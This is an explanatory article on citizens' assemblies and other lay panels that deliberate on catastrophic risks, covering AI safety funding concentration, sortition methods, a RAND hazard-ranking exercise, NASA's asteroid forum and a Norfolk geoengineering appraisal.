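# Citizens' assemblies and public deliberation on catastrophic technological risks

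## Lay panels, catastrophic risks and the dispute over who sets priorities

A lay panel is a group of non-specialists who learn about a public question, discuss it and report what they think. Between 1979 and 2023, public authorities in 28 countries ran 716 such panels, with more than 80,000 participants chosen by lottery, according to *Citizen participation and deliberation* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Town planning, health and the environment are common subjects. Universities, agencies and companies have convened other panels, some of them on technologies and natural hazards that could cause enormous harm, such as genetic engineering, proposals to cool the Earth, artificial intelligence and asteroid strikes.

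Part of the interest in lay panels comes from a dispute over who decides what humanity does about its worst risks. The research field that studies these risks is small, and private donors pay for much of it. Coefficient Giving dominates funding for the part that deals with AI. Called Open Philanthropy until 2025, it gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, while the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million. These figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest for grant-seekers and donors, and many of its numbers are best guesses. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (Lewars, 2026) puts the gap between Coefficient Giving and other funders at ten times or more in almost all cases. Lewars advises donors and runs a fund, so he has a stake in the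 argument, but the bulletin's numbers support his estimate for every funder except Longview. The relative gap may narrow in 2026, for which the bulletin projects $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $350 million from Longview.

Critics object to so few people setting the priorities. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) asked for public deliberation in a field whose outlook they called unrepresentative. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, contrast an "elite-led project" with mass movements such as climate activism. In Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that more people need a say before anyone takes consequential decisions about AI. Defenders of the donors reply that a publicly controlled fund would drift towards familiar causes, and that funding for work on AI safety,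 engineered pandemics and nuclear war would fall sharply.

That reply is a prediction about what the public would choose. An ordinary opinion survey is a poor way to check it, because many respondents will first encounter the subject in the question itself. A lay panel is a better check, though on far fewer people, because its members have time to consider evidence and question experts before giving their views.

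### Catastrophic risk, existential risk and longtermism

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that would kill or seriously harm a large share of the people in a country or the world. Researchers use different thresholds. For a global catastrophe, Cremer and Kemp mention the loss of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people today.

An existential risk is the possibility of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A nuclear war that killed half the world's people would be a catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered. People disagree about what "prospects" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", so a billion peaceful years without much new technology would count as an existential disaster. His colleague Toby Ord writes more loosely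 of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Few people outside the field use "existential risk" in either sense, so a panel that talks about "disaster" or even "the end of the world" may mean something different from what the specialists who briefed it mean.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people who do not yet exist, is a key moral priority. The argument often relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves the Earth. On that estimate, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup> = 10<sup>10</sup> (ten billion) lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive. Someone who thinks that merely possible people do not count in this way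 can accept the same probability and still reach a very different answer, and experts on asteroids or viruses cannot settle that disagreement.

Finally, a longtermist funder is a donor or grant-making body that gives large sums to reduce existential risk, wholly or partly on longtermist grounds. The definition includes "partly" because Coefficient Giving also pays for global health and farm animal welfare, and because a donor can fund AI safety out of fear for people already alive.

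### From commission to official response

DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes how to prepare for one in *Before the Assembly*. A public authority commissions the panel, pays for it and promises to respond to its recommendations. A separate organisation runs the meetings so that the authority cannot steer them. A "content group" of specialists with differing views assembles the evidence, and an independent oversight group monitors everyone involved. A small local assembly in Brazil cost $47,500, while a national one in France cost several million euros.

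When a panel considers a risky technology, the wording of its question can decide the result before the panel meets. A panel asked how its country can get the most from a new technology may never discuss whether to use it at all. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023) tells organisers to share a dilemma rather than sell a solution, and to avoid yes-or-no questions.

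Once the operator has drawn the members by lottery, they receive an information kit of 50 to 200 pages. Experts and interested parties speak to them for equal lengths of time and take their questions, and members can call further speakers if they think something is missing. They then talk, mostly in small groups with trained facilitators, whose job includes preventing confident members from dominating the discussion. Members draft recommendations, revise them over several rounds and vote. DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly* sets the threshold for each recommendation at 75 to 80% support. In the OECD chapter *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Česnulaitytė found that assemblies most commonly require only a simple majority and often attach a minority report. "The panel recommended" can therefore mean that anything from a bare majority to nearly all members agreed.

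Finally, the members give their report to the commissioner, who should publish it and reply. Ireland's government took the unusual step of calling a referendum on abortion in response to its 2016–2018 assembly. Rethink Priorities' *Deliberation may improve decision-making* notes that most panels have influenced decisions only indirectly, if at all.

### A lottery with quotas

Choosing members by lot is called sortition. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that some groups agree to take part far more readily than others, so a plain lottery over the whole population does not produce a fair cross-section in practice. Organisers therefore send out invitations at random, often 10,000 to 30,000 of them, and then hold a second lottery among those who accept, with quotas for traits such as sex, age and education.

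In a hypothetical town, half the adults are women and a third hold a degree. Organisers who want a 12-member panel write to 3,000 residents, and 60 volunteer. Of these, 40 are graduates and 20 are not, and half of each group are women. A simple random draw from this pool would seat eight graduates on average, twice their share of the town. The organisers therefore set quotas of exactly four graduates and exactly six women.

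de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, describe the simplest fair procedure. Draw 12 names, check them against the quotas, and if they fail, put them all back and draw again. The pool contains about 1.4 trillion possible groups of 12, of which about 3.1 billion meet both quotas, so the organisers should expect some 460 draws before one succeeds. A typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas, and at that point redrawing becomes hopelessly slow. The algorithm that de Azevedo and Gölz built gives the same odds without the wait, and it coped with 78 of the 86 real lotteries they tried.

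The quotas give people in the pool unequal chances of a seat: 4 in 40 for each graduate and 8 in 20 for each non-graduate, which is four times as high. The quotas also balance the panel only on the traits they cover, one at a time. In about 3% of the valid panels in this town, all four graduates are of the same sex. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns more generally that a panel can have the right number of women and the right number of young people but too few young women.

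Quotas on age or education do not correct for differences in people's willingness to give up several weekends to talk about a frightening technology, so some organisers add a quota on attitudes to the topic. Rethink Priorities concludes that some self-selection always remains, and "representative" in a panel's report is best read as "balanced on the traits the organisers counted".

### Five formats

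Most of the evidence on catastrophic risks comes from four kinds of lay panel and one kind of online survey that people often group with them. The averages for the four kinds of panel come from Česnulaitytė, who drew on 289 exercises in the OECD's 2020 database.

| Format | Average size | Time | Control of the agenda | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus conference | 16 | 4 days over 2 weeks | Members choose their own questions | Joint report, usually by consensus |
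| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days over 5 weeks | Commissioner sets the question | Collective recommendations |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days over 47 weeks | Commissioner sets the question; members can ask for more evidence | Detailed recommendations, with votes |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Organisers fix the questions and the programme | Opinions before and after |
| Wiki survey | No fixed size | As long as each respondent likes | Organisers write the first statements; respondents add more | A score for each statement |

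It is safer to compare panels by size and length than by name, because the labels are used inconsistently. Česnulaitytė counted five events that called themselves assemblies as juries. The assembly averages rest on only six cases, which ranged from 36 to 161 members, four of them with 99 or more, and typically met over many weekends. The jury figure includes the larger panels that Canadian and Australian organisers favour, which usually have 36 to 45 members. The original American model, from 1971, had 12 to 24.

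The formats also differ in what one can learn from them. In a consensus conference, which the Danish Board of Technology devised in 1987, members spend a preparatory weekend deciding what to ask the experts. If they never mention catastrophe, that is evidence about their concerns, which it would not be if an official had written the questions. But because the members seek consensus, a fear that only three of them share may drop out of the report. A jury gives a reasoned verdict on a question someone else has set. An assembly has time to turn general worries into specific proposals and to show how many members support each one.

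A deliberative poll, which James Fishkin developed in 1988, measures how people's opinions change when they learn about an issue and discuss it. The organisers survey a random sample, brief the participants, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and then repeat the survey. If a control group that did not deliberate answers the same questions, the organisers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of that week's news. In 2017 South Korea brought 471 citizens together for three days to decide whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They recommended resuming construction, and the government followed the recommendation. However, participants in a deliberative poll can endorse only the options included in the questionnaire.

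The wiki survey is the odd one out. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, introduced it as a survey that respondents help to write. Each person sees two statements, picks one, sees another pair, and goes on for as long as they like; at any point they can add a statement, which later respondents will see if the organiser approves it. New York City's mayor's office started with 25 ideas for a greener city, and over about four months 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and submitted 464 ideas of their own. A statistical model then estimates how much each respondent values each statement, including the many that the respondent never saw. The score of statement *i* is

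$$s_i = \frac{100}{J(K-1)}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{k\neq i}\Phi(\theta_{j,i}-\theta_{j,k})$$

where there are *J* respondents and *K* statements, $\theta_{j,i}$ is the value that respondent *j* puts on statement *i*, and $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing one statement over the other. In words, the score is the estimated chance that the statement beats a random rival for a random respondent. A score of 50 means that it wins as often as it loses.

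This measure is purely relative. If a statement about human extinction scored 70, that would show that respondents tended to prefer it to the other statements on the list, but not that they were alarmed. Adding twenty very popular statements to the list would lower its score even if nobody changed their mind.

A wiki survey is also not deliberation in the full sense, which Rethink Priorities describes as a collective exchange of reasons among equals who aim at a shared judgment. Respondents aren't briefed, don't question experts and don't hear one another's reasons. Salganik and Levy put the voting and the results on separate screens to keep people from following the crowd. That is sensible in a survey, but deliberation depends on participants influencing one another. The basic design also doesn't select participants by lottery. New York publicised its survey at community meetings and on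 social media, and whoever was interested took part. An organiser can, however, put a wiki survey to a random sample or add a discussion afterwards.

### What a panel's answer can mean

A panel on a dangerous technology may have to say how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, how much risk is acceptable, or what to spend on preventing it. Reports on panels often fail to distinguish these questions.

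Suppose specialists put the chance of a pandemic starting in a laboratory at 1 in 1,000 per decade and the toll at 100 million deaths. The expected loss is 100,000 deaths a decade. A panel can ask where the probability came from but has little to add to it. Specialists can also estimate the deaths, but members may reasonably think that 100 million deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over a century. Whether the research that creates the risk is worth it depends on values, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* calls assemblies "exceptionally well suited" to judging such questions, in contrast to diagnosing an urgent technical fault. Spending decisions also depend on what else the money could buy. Members who fully accept the specialists' briefing may still rank the pandemic below cancer care, perhaps because they doubt that the money would prevent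 it or assume that somebody else is already paying. A low spending priority is therefore weak evidence that a panel thought the disaster unlikely.

Wording can mislead in the same way. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a citizens' panel on a technique that turns fibre-optic cables into vibration detectors and has obvious uses in surveillance. The organisers suspect that members took "priority research areas" to mean good uses of the technique, and so did not prioritise research on preventing bad ones. Anyone who saw only the votes might conclude that members were not worried about misuse. The organisers found the discussions essential for understanding why people voted as they did.

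So there are three things to ask of any panel before citing it on catastrophic risk:

- Was a catastrophic outcome on the agenda, whether in the question, the briefing kit or the list of statements?
- Who explained it to the members?
- What did the panel say about it, in discussion as well as in the votes?

We learn almost nothing about how the public would rank catastrophic risk from a report that omits it, unless the topic was on the panel's agenda or members were free to raise it themselves. If it was on the agenda, the choice of speakers matters, because members who heard about extinction only from a campaigner, or only from a sceptic, heard one side. A panel that heard the case and found it far-fetched also reached a different conclusion from one that took it seriously but still wanted the money spent elsewhere.

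## National hazards and asteroid impacts: lay rankings for US agencies

Two American exercises asked lay people to consider rare disasters. In autumn 2012, 26 people in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica ranked ten threats to the United States, from tornadoes to a terrorist nuclear bomb. In November 2014, 186 people in Phoenix and Boston spent a day advising NASA on asteroids, including one big enough to harm everyone on Earth. Both groups worked from prepared figures and gave reasons, so we can see how they treated an unlikely disaster and, with some guesswork, why.

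### The Carnegie Mellon method

The 2012 exercise used a method developed at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to replace earlier ways of comparing environmental risks. In 1987 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that officials too often considered these risks one at a time and reacted to political perceptions rather than to the size of the risk. The comparisons that followed were often improvised. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) objected in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most of them described risks in widely varying terms, and that nobody had checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

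Specialists do the preparation. They choose the risks, choose the attributes that people might care about, and describe every risk on a summary sheet in the same format. Then the rankers take over. In the homeland security version, a session lasts five to six hours and goes like this:

1. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
2. Each person ranks the attributes by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks that those priorities imply.
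3. Each person compares the two orders and ranks the risks again.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each person ranks the risks once more, alone, and is free to depart from the group.

The calculation in step 2 is meant to catch inconsistency. Suppose a woman says that deaths matter most to her, but she has ranked oil spills (one expected death a year) above pandemic influenza (4,000). In the calculated order, influenza will rank far higher. She then has to decide whether she misread the sheets or cares more about polluted coasts than she had said.

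The developers tested the method on 22 health and safety risks at an imaginary middle school. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) asked 218 risk managers to rank these risks and found that the direct and calculated rankings agreed reasonably well. RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, later counted more than 200 risk managers and more than 100 lay people who had used the method in the United States, China, Britain and the United Arab Emirates.

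### Ten hazards and 26 people

*Assessing Homeland Security Risks* (Lundberg and Willis, 2015) describes the estimates behind the first known use of the method on homeland security. Russell Lundberg did the work as a doctoral student at RAND's graduate school, supervised by Henry Willis. They chose ten hazards of the kinds that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) handles, aiming for variety in cause, frequency and scale rather than a complete list.

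Each sheet covered 17 attributes. Some were numbers, such as expected deaths per year, deaths in the worst single event, and injuries, while others were ratings, such as those for psychological harm, environmental damage and disruption of government. Five were unrelated to the size of the harm, including whether the hazard is natural and how far individuals can control their exposure. All the attributes described the country as a whole, and facilitators reminded people not to think only of their own neighbourhood.

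The researchers recruited most of the participants through online advertisements, paid them $100 each, and picked a mix of ages, races and education levels. They did not use sortition, and 17 of the 26 participants had a degree. The participants met in three separate groups. The order in the table below comes from averaging their final individual rankings.

| Final order | Hazard | Expected deaths per year | Deaths in the worst single event | Rank given by each of the three groups |
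|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pandemic influenza | 4,000 | 300,000–2,000,000 | 1, 2, 1 |
| 2 | Hurricanes | 40 | 2,000–4,000 | 4, 3, 2 |
| 3 | Earthquakes | 100 | 5,000–20,000 | 2, 4, 3 |
| 4 | Tornadoes | 40 | 300–700 | 6, 6, 4 |
| 5 | Terrorist nuclear detonation | 200 | 100,000–800,000 | 3, 1, 6 |
| 6 | Terrorist bombings | 10 | 200–2,000 | 7, 5, 5 |
| 7 | Toxic industrial chemical accidents | 8 | 3,000–20,000 | 5, 7, 8 |
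| 8 | Oil spills | 1 | 200 | 8, 8, 7 |
| 9 | Anthrax attacks | 20 | 3,000–20,000 | 9, 10, 9 |
| 10 | Cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure | 0 | 0–10 | 10, 9, 10 |

The rare hazards with very large worst cases were spread across the ranking. Influenza came first, but it also kills the most people in an average year, so we can infer little from its rank about how participants treated worst cases. The nuclear detonation came fifth and anthrax ninth, although anthrax's worst case is about as deadly as an earthquake's.

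The final order has a rank correlation of 0.83 with an order based only on expected deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its correlation with an order based on deaths in the worst single event is only 0.5 to 0.6, depending on which end of the uncertainty ranges one uses. With ten hazards, the difference is suggestive at best. It is still odd, because participants placed deaths in the worst single event among the three attributes that concerned them most. They also had firmer figures for it. Lundberg and Willis found that the uncertainty ranges overlap for 26 of the 45 pairs of hazards on expected deaths, but for only 8 pairs on deaths in the worst single event.

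#### An earthquake or a nuclear bomb?

The estimates of expected deaths are 100 a year for earthquakes and 200 a year for a terrorist nuclear detonation, a small difference given that some estimates in this exercise are uncertain by a factor of a hundred or more. The worst cases differ much more, with 5,000 to 20,000 deaths for an earthquake and 100,000 to 800,000 for a detonation.

If all the expected deaths came from worst-case events, the low end of each range would mean one such earthquake every 50 years (5,000 ÷ 100) and one such detonation every 500 years (100,000 ÷ 200). At the high end, the intervals would be 200 and 4,000 years. Someone who cared only about expected deaths would rank the detonation slightly above earthquakes, and someone especially averse to mass death would rank it well above them. But the participants, on average, ranked earthquakes third and the detonation fifth.

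Other consequences don't explain this very well, because the detonation also had the larger economic worst case ($1 trillion to $10 trillion, against $60 billion to $1 trillion) and the higher rating for disruption of government. In the group discussions, people disagreed about how likely a detonation was, which explains it better. Some argued that only a state, the United States, had ever used nuclear weapons, and only in war. Others thought that weapons keep advancing and that such an attack was bound to happen eventually. Individual ranks for most hazards clustered around one value, but those for the nuclear detonation were spread widely with no clear peak. The overall rank of fifth therefore averages the views of people who were very worried and people who were not, and probably few of them thought it a middling threat.

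Two other pairs of hazards in the table have similar expected deaths but different worst cases. Participants ranked hurricanes above tornadoes, whose worst case is less deadly, but they also ranked terrorist bombings above chemical accidents, whose worst case is about ten times as deadly. These pairs give no sign that participants consistently ranked hazards higher for having a deadlier worst case.

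#### How far people moved

Members of the same group agreed with one another more at the end of the day than at the start. The average correlation between two members' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group and from 0.15 to 0.54 in another. In the third group it rose from 0.44 to 0.54, which could be chance. In a regression of people's final rankings, the coefficient was 0.66 for the group's joint ranking and 0.36 for the person's own first ranking.

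This could mean that people learned from each other or that they gave in to the group. The researchers favour learning. Participants scored the sessions 5.2 out of 6 for hearing different views, though members of a conformist group might well give the same score. Better evidence for learning is that individual rankings stayed as close as before to the orders implied by the hazards' various consequences, or moved closer. Hurricane Sandy struck the east coast between the Pittsburgh workshop and the two in California, and hurricanes did not rise noticeably in the rankings as a result, though with so few participants only a large effect would have shown up.

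In *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), the same researchers compared the method with a survey of RAND's nationally representative American Life Panel. The survey was meant to capture quick, intuitive reactions, and the workshops were meant to capture slower reasoning. They concluded that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed less evidence of bias. This is encouraging for the method, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberation, because workshop members volunteer to spend a day discussing risks and many people in a national sample never would.

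The 2012 ranking differed from official priorities. DHS's second four-yearly strategic review listed six main drivers of homeland security risk, including four that concerned terrorism and one that concerned natural disasters. Participants on average ranked the four natural hazards highest, although one of the three groups put the nuclear detonation first and another put it third. There were only 26 volunteers, but the result is some evidence against the idea that lay people, given figures, will always focus on the most frightening threat.

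The rankings provide much less information about the largest risks. Even the high estimate for pandemic influenza, two million deaths, is under 1% of the US population. Participants were not asked to rank engineered pandemics or war between nuclear powers, so the results are not evidence that they considered these risks low.

### National risk registers

A national risk register is a government's list of the main hazards facing a country, with estimates of how likely and how damaging each one is. Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Switzerland all produce a register or something similar. Governments have rarely convened lay panels to help with these registers, and documented examples are hard to find in any of the four countries, including from 2025 and 2026.

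The Dutch national risk assessment tries to take public values into account, but Lundberg and Willis thought its method for doing so had limited validity. In the United States, DHS prepared comparable descriptions of hazards for its second strategic review and gave them to experts. It also adapted the Carnegie Mellon method to compare threats that cross the border, such as terrorism, narcotics and invasive species, as Susel, Lasley and colleagues (2016) describe in *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*.

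Most countries have no considered public view of the national register to compare with the official view. Secrecy is an obstacle, since some of the evidence on terrorism is classified, but it may not be decisive. The 2012 sheets used only open sources, and Lundberg and Willis think it unclear whether classified material would give a better picture of rare or novel attacks. Cost is unlikely to be the problem either, since 26 people can rank ten hazards in three one-day workshops.

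### The NASA asteroid forum

NASA consulted the public separately about asteroids, which were also not among the ten hazards. Its Asteroid Initiative aimed to find every asteroid that threatens people and work out what to do about it. It also aimed to bring an asteroid, or a boulder from one, into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to visit. The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST) organised the public forum. Arizona State University led the network, which was made up of universities, science museums and policy organisations.

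*Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) gives a full account of how participants were recruited. ECAST advertised the forums through press releases, social media and Craigslist, and 466 people applied. The organisers chose from these applicants to match the populations of Arizona and Massachusetts, limiting the number of space enthusiasts and excluding people with a financial interest. By the report's main count, 98 people came in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. Few people who had not finished high school took part, despite the effort to match the state populations. Participants' strongest reason for coming was to learn about NASA's future missions.

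The day began with a 40-minute planetarium show. Participants then sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, and each session had a short video, a discussion, written answers from experts, and a vote. NASA, the agency that would spend the money, helped choose the questions, reviewed the briefing material, and provided the experts. Participants mostly agreed that the information was unbiased, but less strongly than they agreed with most other statements about the event.

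#### Finding asteroids

Participants learned that astronomers had already found well over 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, the "planet-killers", and that none of these was likely to threaten the Earth in the next few centuries. Detection was less complete for smaller objects that could destroy a city or a region. Participants who voted for better detection were therefore voting mostly to guard against regional disasters.

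There were three options:

- keep the existing telescopes, at $10 million to $20 million a year;
- extend the network on the ground, at about $50 million a year for several decades;
- launch one or two infrared telescopes into space, at about $500 million each.

The space telescopes won 88.2% of first choices, the larger ground network 8.1% and the existing system 3.8%. All 27 tables put the space option first in their written plans. They said it gave the most comprehensive coverage, was feasible and was a long-term investment. A woman in Phoenix argued that the real waste would be paying for a ground system that was less likely to work.

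Participants may have picked the best option because someone else was paying, a possibility Tomblin and colleagues raise. Of the 27 plans, 18 mentioned cost, but only three questioned whether the money would be available, and nobody had to say what NASA should give up in return. However, the choice was less extravagant than it looks. The briefing cards called space telescopes the most expensive option, yet $50 million a year for 30 years comes to $1.5 billion, as much as three of them. Participants who worked this out could have preferred the space option on cost alone.

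#### Deflecting them

In the second session, participants considered what to do if astronomers found an asteroid that might hit Earth. They could choose civil defence (warning people and preparing for the impact), a kinetic impactor (a spacecraft that rams the asteroid), a nuclear blast, or no action. If the possible impact was at least 20 years away, they could also choose a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies alongside the asteroid for years and slowly pulls it off course. They could choose more than one option. Everyone first considered an asteroid that might hit in four years. Half then considered one that threatened a continent, and the other half considered a planet-killer.

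The figures below are the percentages of participants who chose each response in eight of the ten scenarios.

| Scenario | No action | Civil defence | Kinetic impactor | Nuclear blast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–100 m wide, 4 years away, 75% chance of impact | 3.8 | 75.5 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| The same, 25% chance | 6.0 | 72.3 | 62.0 | 41.0 |
| 500 m–1 km wide, 4 years away, 75% chance | 4.9 | 60.6 | 41.8 | 85.8 |
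| Continental damage, 20 years away, 50% chance | 2.2 | 43.3 | 60.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, 10% chance | 21.1 | 44.4 | 48.9 | 41.1 |
| Planet-killer, 20 years away, 10% chance | 6.4 | 40.4 | 47.8 | 70.2 |
| The same, 50% chance | 6.4 | 42.6 | 43.6 | 74.5 |
| Planet-killer, 50–100 years away, 10% chance | 14.9 | 24.5 | 42.6 | 39.4 |

The size of the disaster seems to have changed how people responded to its probability. For the continental asteroid, lowering the chance of impact from 50% to 10% raised support for doing nothing from 2% to 21% and reduced support for a nuclear blast by 32 percentage points. For the asteroid that threatened global disaster, the probability hardly mattered, and a 10% chance drew almost as much support for a nuclear blast as a 50% chance. Many specialists in catastrophic risk would probably welcome this attitude.

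The order of the questions could have produced part of the difference between the groups. The continental group first considered a 50% chance of impact and then a 10% chance, while the planet-killer group started at 10% and then considered 50%. People in the planet-killer group who had already chosen a nuclear blast at 10% had no reason to drop it when the danger grew. The report gives no way of telling how much of the difference came from this ordering.

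Support for a nuclear blast also depended on the time available, falling from 70% to 39% when the planet-killing asteroid was 50 to 100 years away. People may have cared less about a later generation, or they may have wanted to wait for better technology, which is sensible with half a century to prepare. Among those who wrote in their own answers to the long-range scenarios, the most common suggestions were to study the problem further and to develop new technology.

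The support for nuclear weapons surprised the organisers. Many participants disliked the option on ethical or political grounds and chose it only when the asteroid was large. One wrote, "Just blast that sucker and hope for the best." A minority refused even then, while others would have used nuclear weapons in every scenario. Those who preferred to ram the asteroid often said that a nuclear launch would need agreement among rival powers. Some misunderstood the physics and worried about radioactive fragments falling to Earth, which is unlikely if the explosion happens years before the predicted impact. Still, Tomblin and colleagues counted 28 kinds of concern in the written answers on the four-year scenarios, 18 of which were not on the briefing cards.

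Participants used the probabilities loosely, to argue for having a backup plan or for acting at all ("Even a 10% probability is significant"). Hardly anyone multiplied a probability by a loss to get an expected loss, and a few people got the probabilities backwards. Participants rarely discussed cost when the asteroid was four years away, but did so more often when it was 20 years away.

Votes on who should be in charge shifted during the morning. Participants could back more than one body. For detection, 61% supported a partnership led by the United States and 57% an international consortium that included NASA. After participants considered impact scenarios, the consortium led with 62% to 76%, depending on the scenario. At the Phoenix table that the report describes in detail, several people began by distrusting other countries but ended up designing a single international agency with an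 elected board. One man objected because he wanted NASA to act alone.

The forum provides less evidence about priorities. Outside the detection session, every question about defence assumed that the asteroid was already on its way, with at least a 10% chance of impact. Nobody asked participants how much to spend against a one-in-a-million chance, or whether asteroid defence deserves money more than pandemic preparedness. *NASA considers public values in its asteroid initiative*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, did treat the forum as a matter of public spending. It found the case for the detection programme compelling and its cost modest, and praised NASA for giving taxpayers a say.

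#### What NASA did with the results

According to the organisers' conference abstract, *Bridging the Expert and Citizen Divide*, the forums were meant to inform NASA's decisions at an early stage. ECAST sent NASA an interim report on the lunar-orbit mission on 1 December 2014, about two weeks after the Boston forum, and presented a draft of the full results in March 2015. Participants had heard only that NASA would use their views in a general way.

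On the lunar-orbit mission, 76% of participants preferred fetching a boulder to capturing a whole asteroid. NASA chose the boulder option that March but cancelled the mission in 2017. There is less evidence that the forum influenced planetary defence. The project page *A Participatory Technology Assessment of NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, from Arizona State's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), lists a March 2018 item that the organisers describe as being about the forum's influence on NASA's planetary defence office.

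NASA has since crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid, in the DART test of 2022, and started building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to look for dangerous asteroids. Both projects fit the votes in Phoenix and Boston. But NASA might well have done the same without the forum, because kinetic impactors were on the ballot only after specialists had proposed them, and participants had already been told in the briefing material that many experts wanted a space telescope.

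## Geoengineering options appraised by citizens and specialists

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate to counter climate change, and it could itself cause a catastrophe. Some proposals would remove carbon dioxide from the air. Others would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The best known of these is stratospheric aerosol injection, which would spread fine particles, usually sulphates, more than 18 kilometres up, much as a large volcanic eruption does.

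Merk, Klaus and colleagues (2019), in *Public perceptions of climate engineering*, list the main dangers of injecting particles into the atmosphere to mask warming. Someone would have to keep renewing the particles for centuries, until greenhouse gas levels had fallen. If the injections suddenly stopped, the masked warming would arrive within a few years. The particles could harm ecosystems, the ozone layer and people's health, and countries might come into conflict over whether to use them and how much. Merk and colleagues compared a German citizens' jury with people who had only answered a survey. In an earlier study in Norfolk, England, citizens and specialists judged the same list of options.

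### The emergency framing

By 2012 specialists had assessed geoengineering many times, and aerosol injection often came out as effective, feasible and cheap. Bellamy, Chilvers and colleagues (2013), in *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, argued that framing strongly influenced this result. Many assessments assumed that efforts to cut emissions had failed, or that the world faced a "climate emergency", and compared geoengineering proposals only with each other. Speed matters most in an emergency, and very little apart from reflecting sunlight could cool the planet within months, so the emergency premise largely determines which option ranks highest.

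Exercises with the public had a milder version of the problem. *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change* (Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan, 2014) reports that earlier workshops had mentioned emission cuts but asked people only to judge a single geoengineering proposal or compare several with each other, never to compare geoengineering with wind farms on equal terms. In Carbon Brief's *How we can make good decisions about geoengineering*, the researchers also complained that narrow assessments hide social questions under technical criteria.

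In Norfolk, the researchers asked simply how to respond to climate change, and listed geoengineering alongside ways of cutting emissions. They began with an open discussion before mentioning geoengineering. Neither group of citizens brought it up by name, though some people talked about planting forests and about the sea absorbing carbon. The researchers also avoided describing any option as natural, because earlier work had shown that the idea sways people, but the citizens raised the idea themselves.

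In his doctoral thesis, *‘Opening up’ geoengineering appraisal*, Bellamy (2013) takes seriously an objection from the other side, that giving geoengineering a place beside wind power may make it look normal. He also grants that people who talk of an emergency have a legitimate worry. Comparing geoengineering with other responses to climate change doesn't settle whether to use it in an emergency. Someone can rank aerosol injection near the bottom as a general response and still want it if an ice sheet starts to collapse.

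### Deliberative Mapping in Norfolk

In Deliberative Mapping, citizens and specialists work separately through the same four steps (options, criteria, scores and weights) and meet partway through. Thirteen citizens took part in 2012. The researchers chose them from volunteers who had answered an online survey about "global environmental challenges", aiming to match the county on age and occupation, balance men and women, and include a range of views on climate change. They excluded anyone with environmental expertise. The twelve specialists came from universities, campaign groups and charities, industry and government. A thirteenth, who had a vested interest in a cloud-brightening scheme, withdrew during the first interview, complaining that politicians would treat the scores as facts.

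Everyone appraised seven core options:

- voluntary low-carbon living, meaning voluntary cuts in energy use;
- offshore wind;
- a new carbon market;
- biochar, a kind of charcoal that farmers add to soil and that locks up carbon;
- machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air for storage;
- stratospheric aerosol injection;
- business as usual.

The citizens added large-scale tree planting and nuclear fusion. The researchers left out flood defences and other ways of adapting to climate change because they thought these were too local to compare with the other options.

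Next, the citizens wrote down criteria for judging the options, first alone, then in pairs, then in a men's group and a women's group. The researchers sorted these 32 criteria into seven categories. The specialists came up with 61 criteria and, unlike the citizens, treated politics as a separate category. Only the citizens treated safety as a separate category, and only they asked how long an option's effects would last, whether its environmental damage was reversible, and whether someone could misuse it.

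The citizens met the specialists several weeks later, but only two of the twelve came, a volcanologist involved in research on aerosol injection and a manager from a conservation charity. The citizens spent about 15 minutes at each of three tables, and at the third Bellamy tried to represent the ten specialists who were absent. Some citizens became slightly more open to geoengineering afterwards, apparently because hearing about real research made it seem less of a fantasy.

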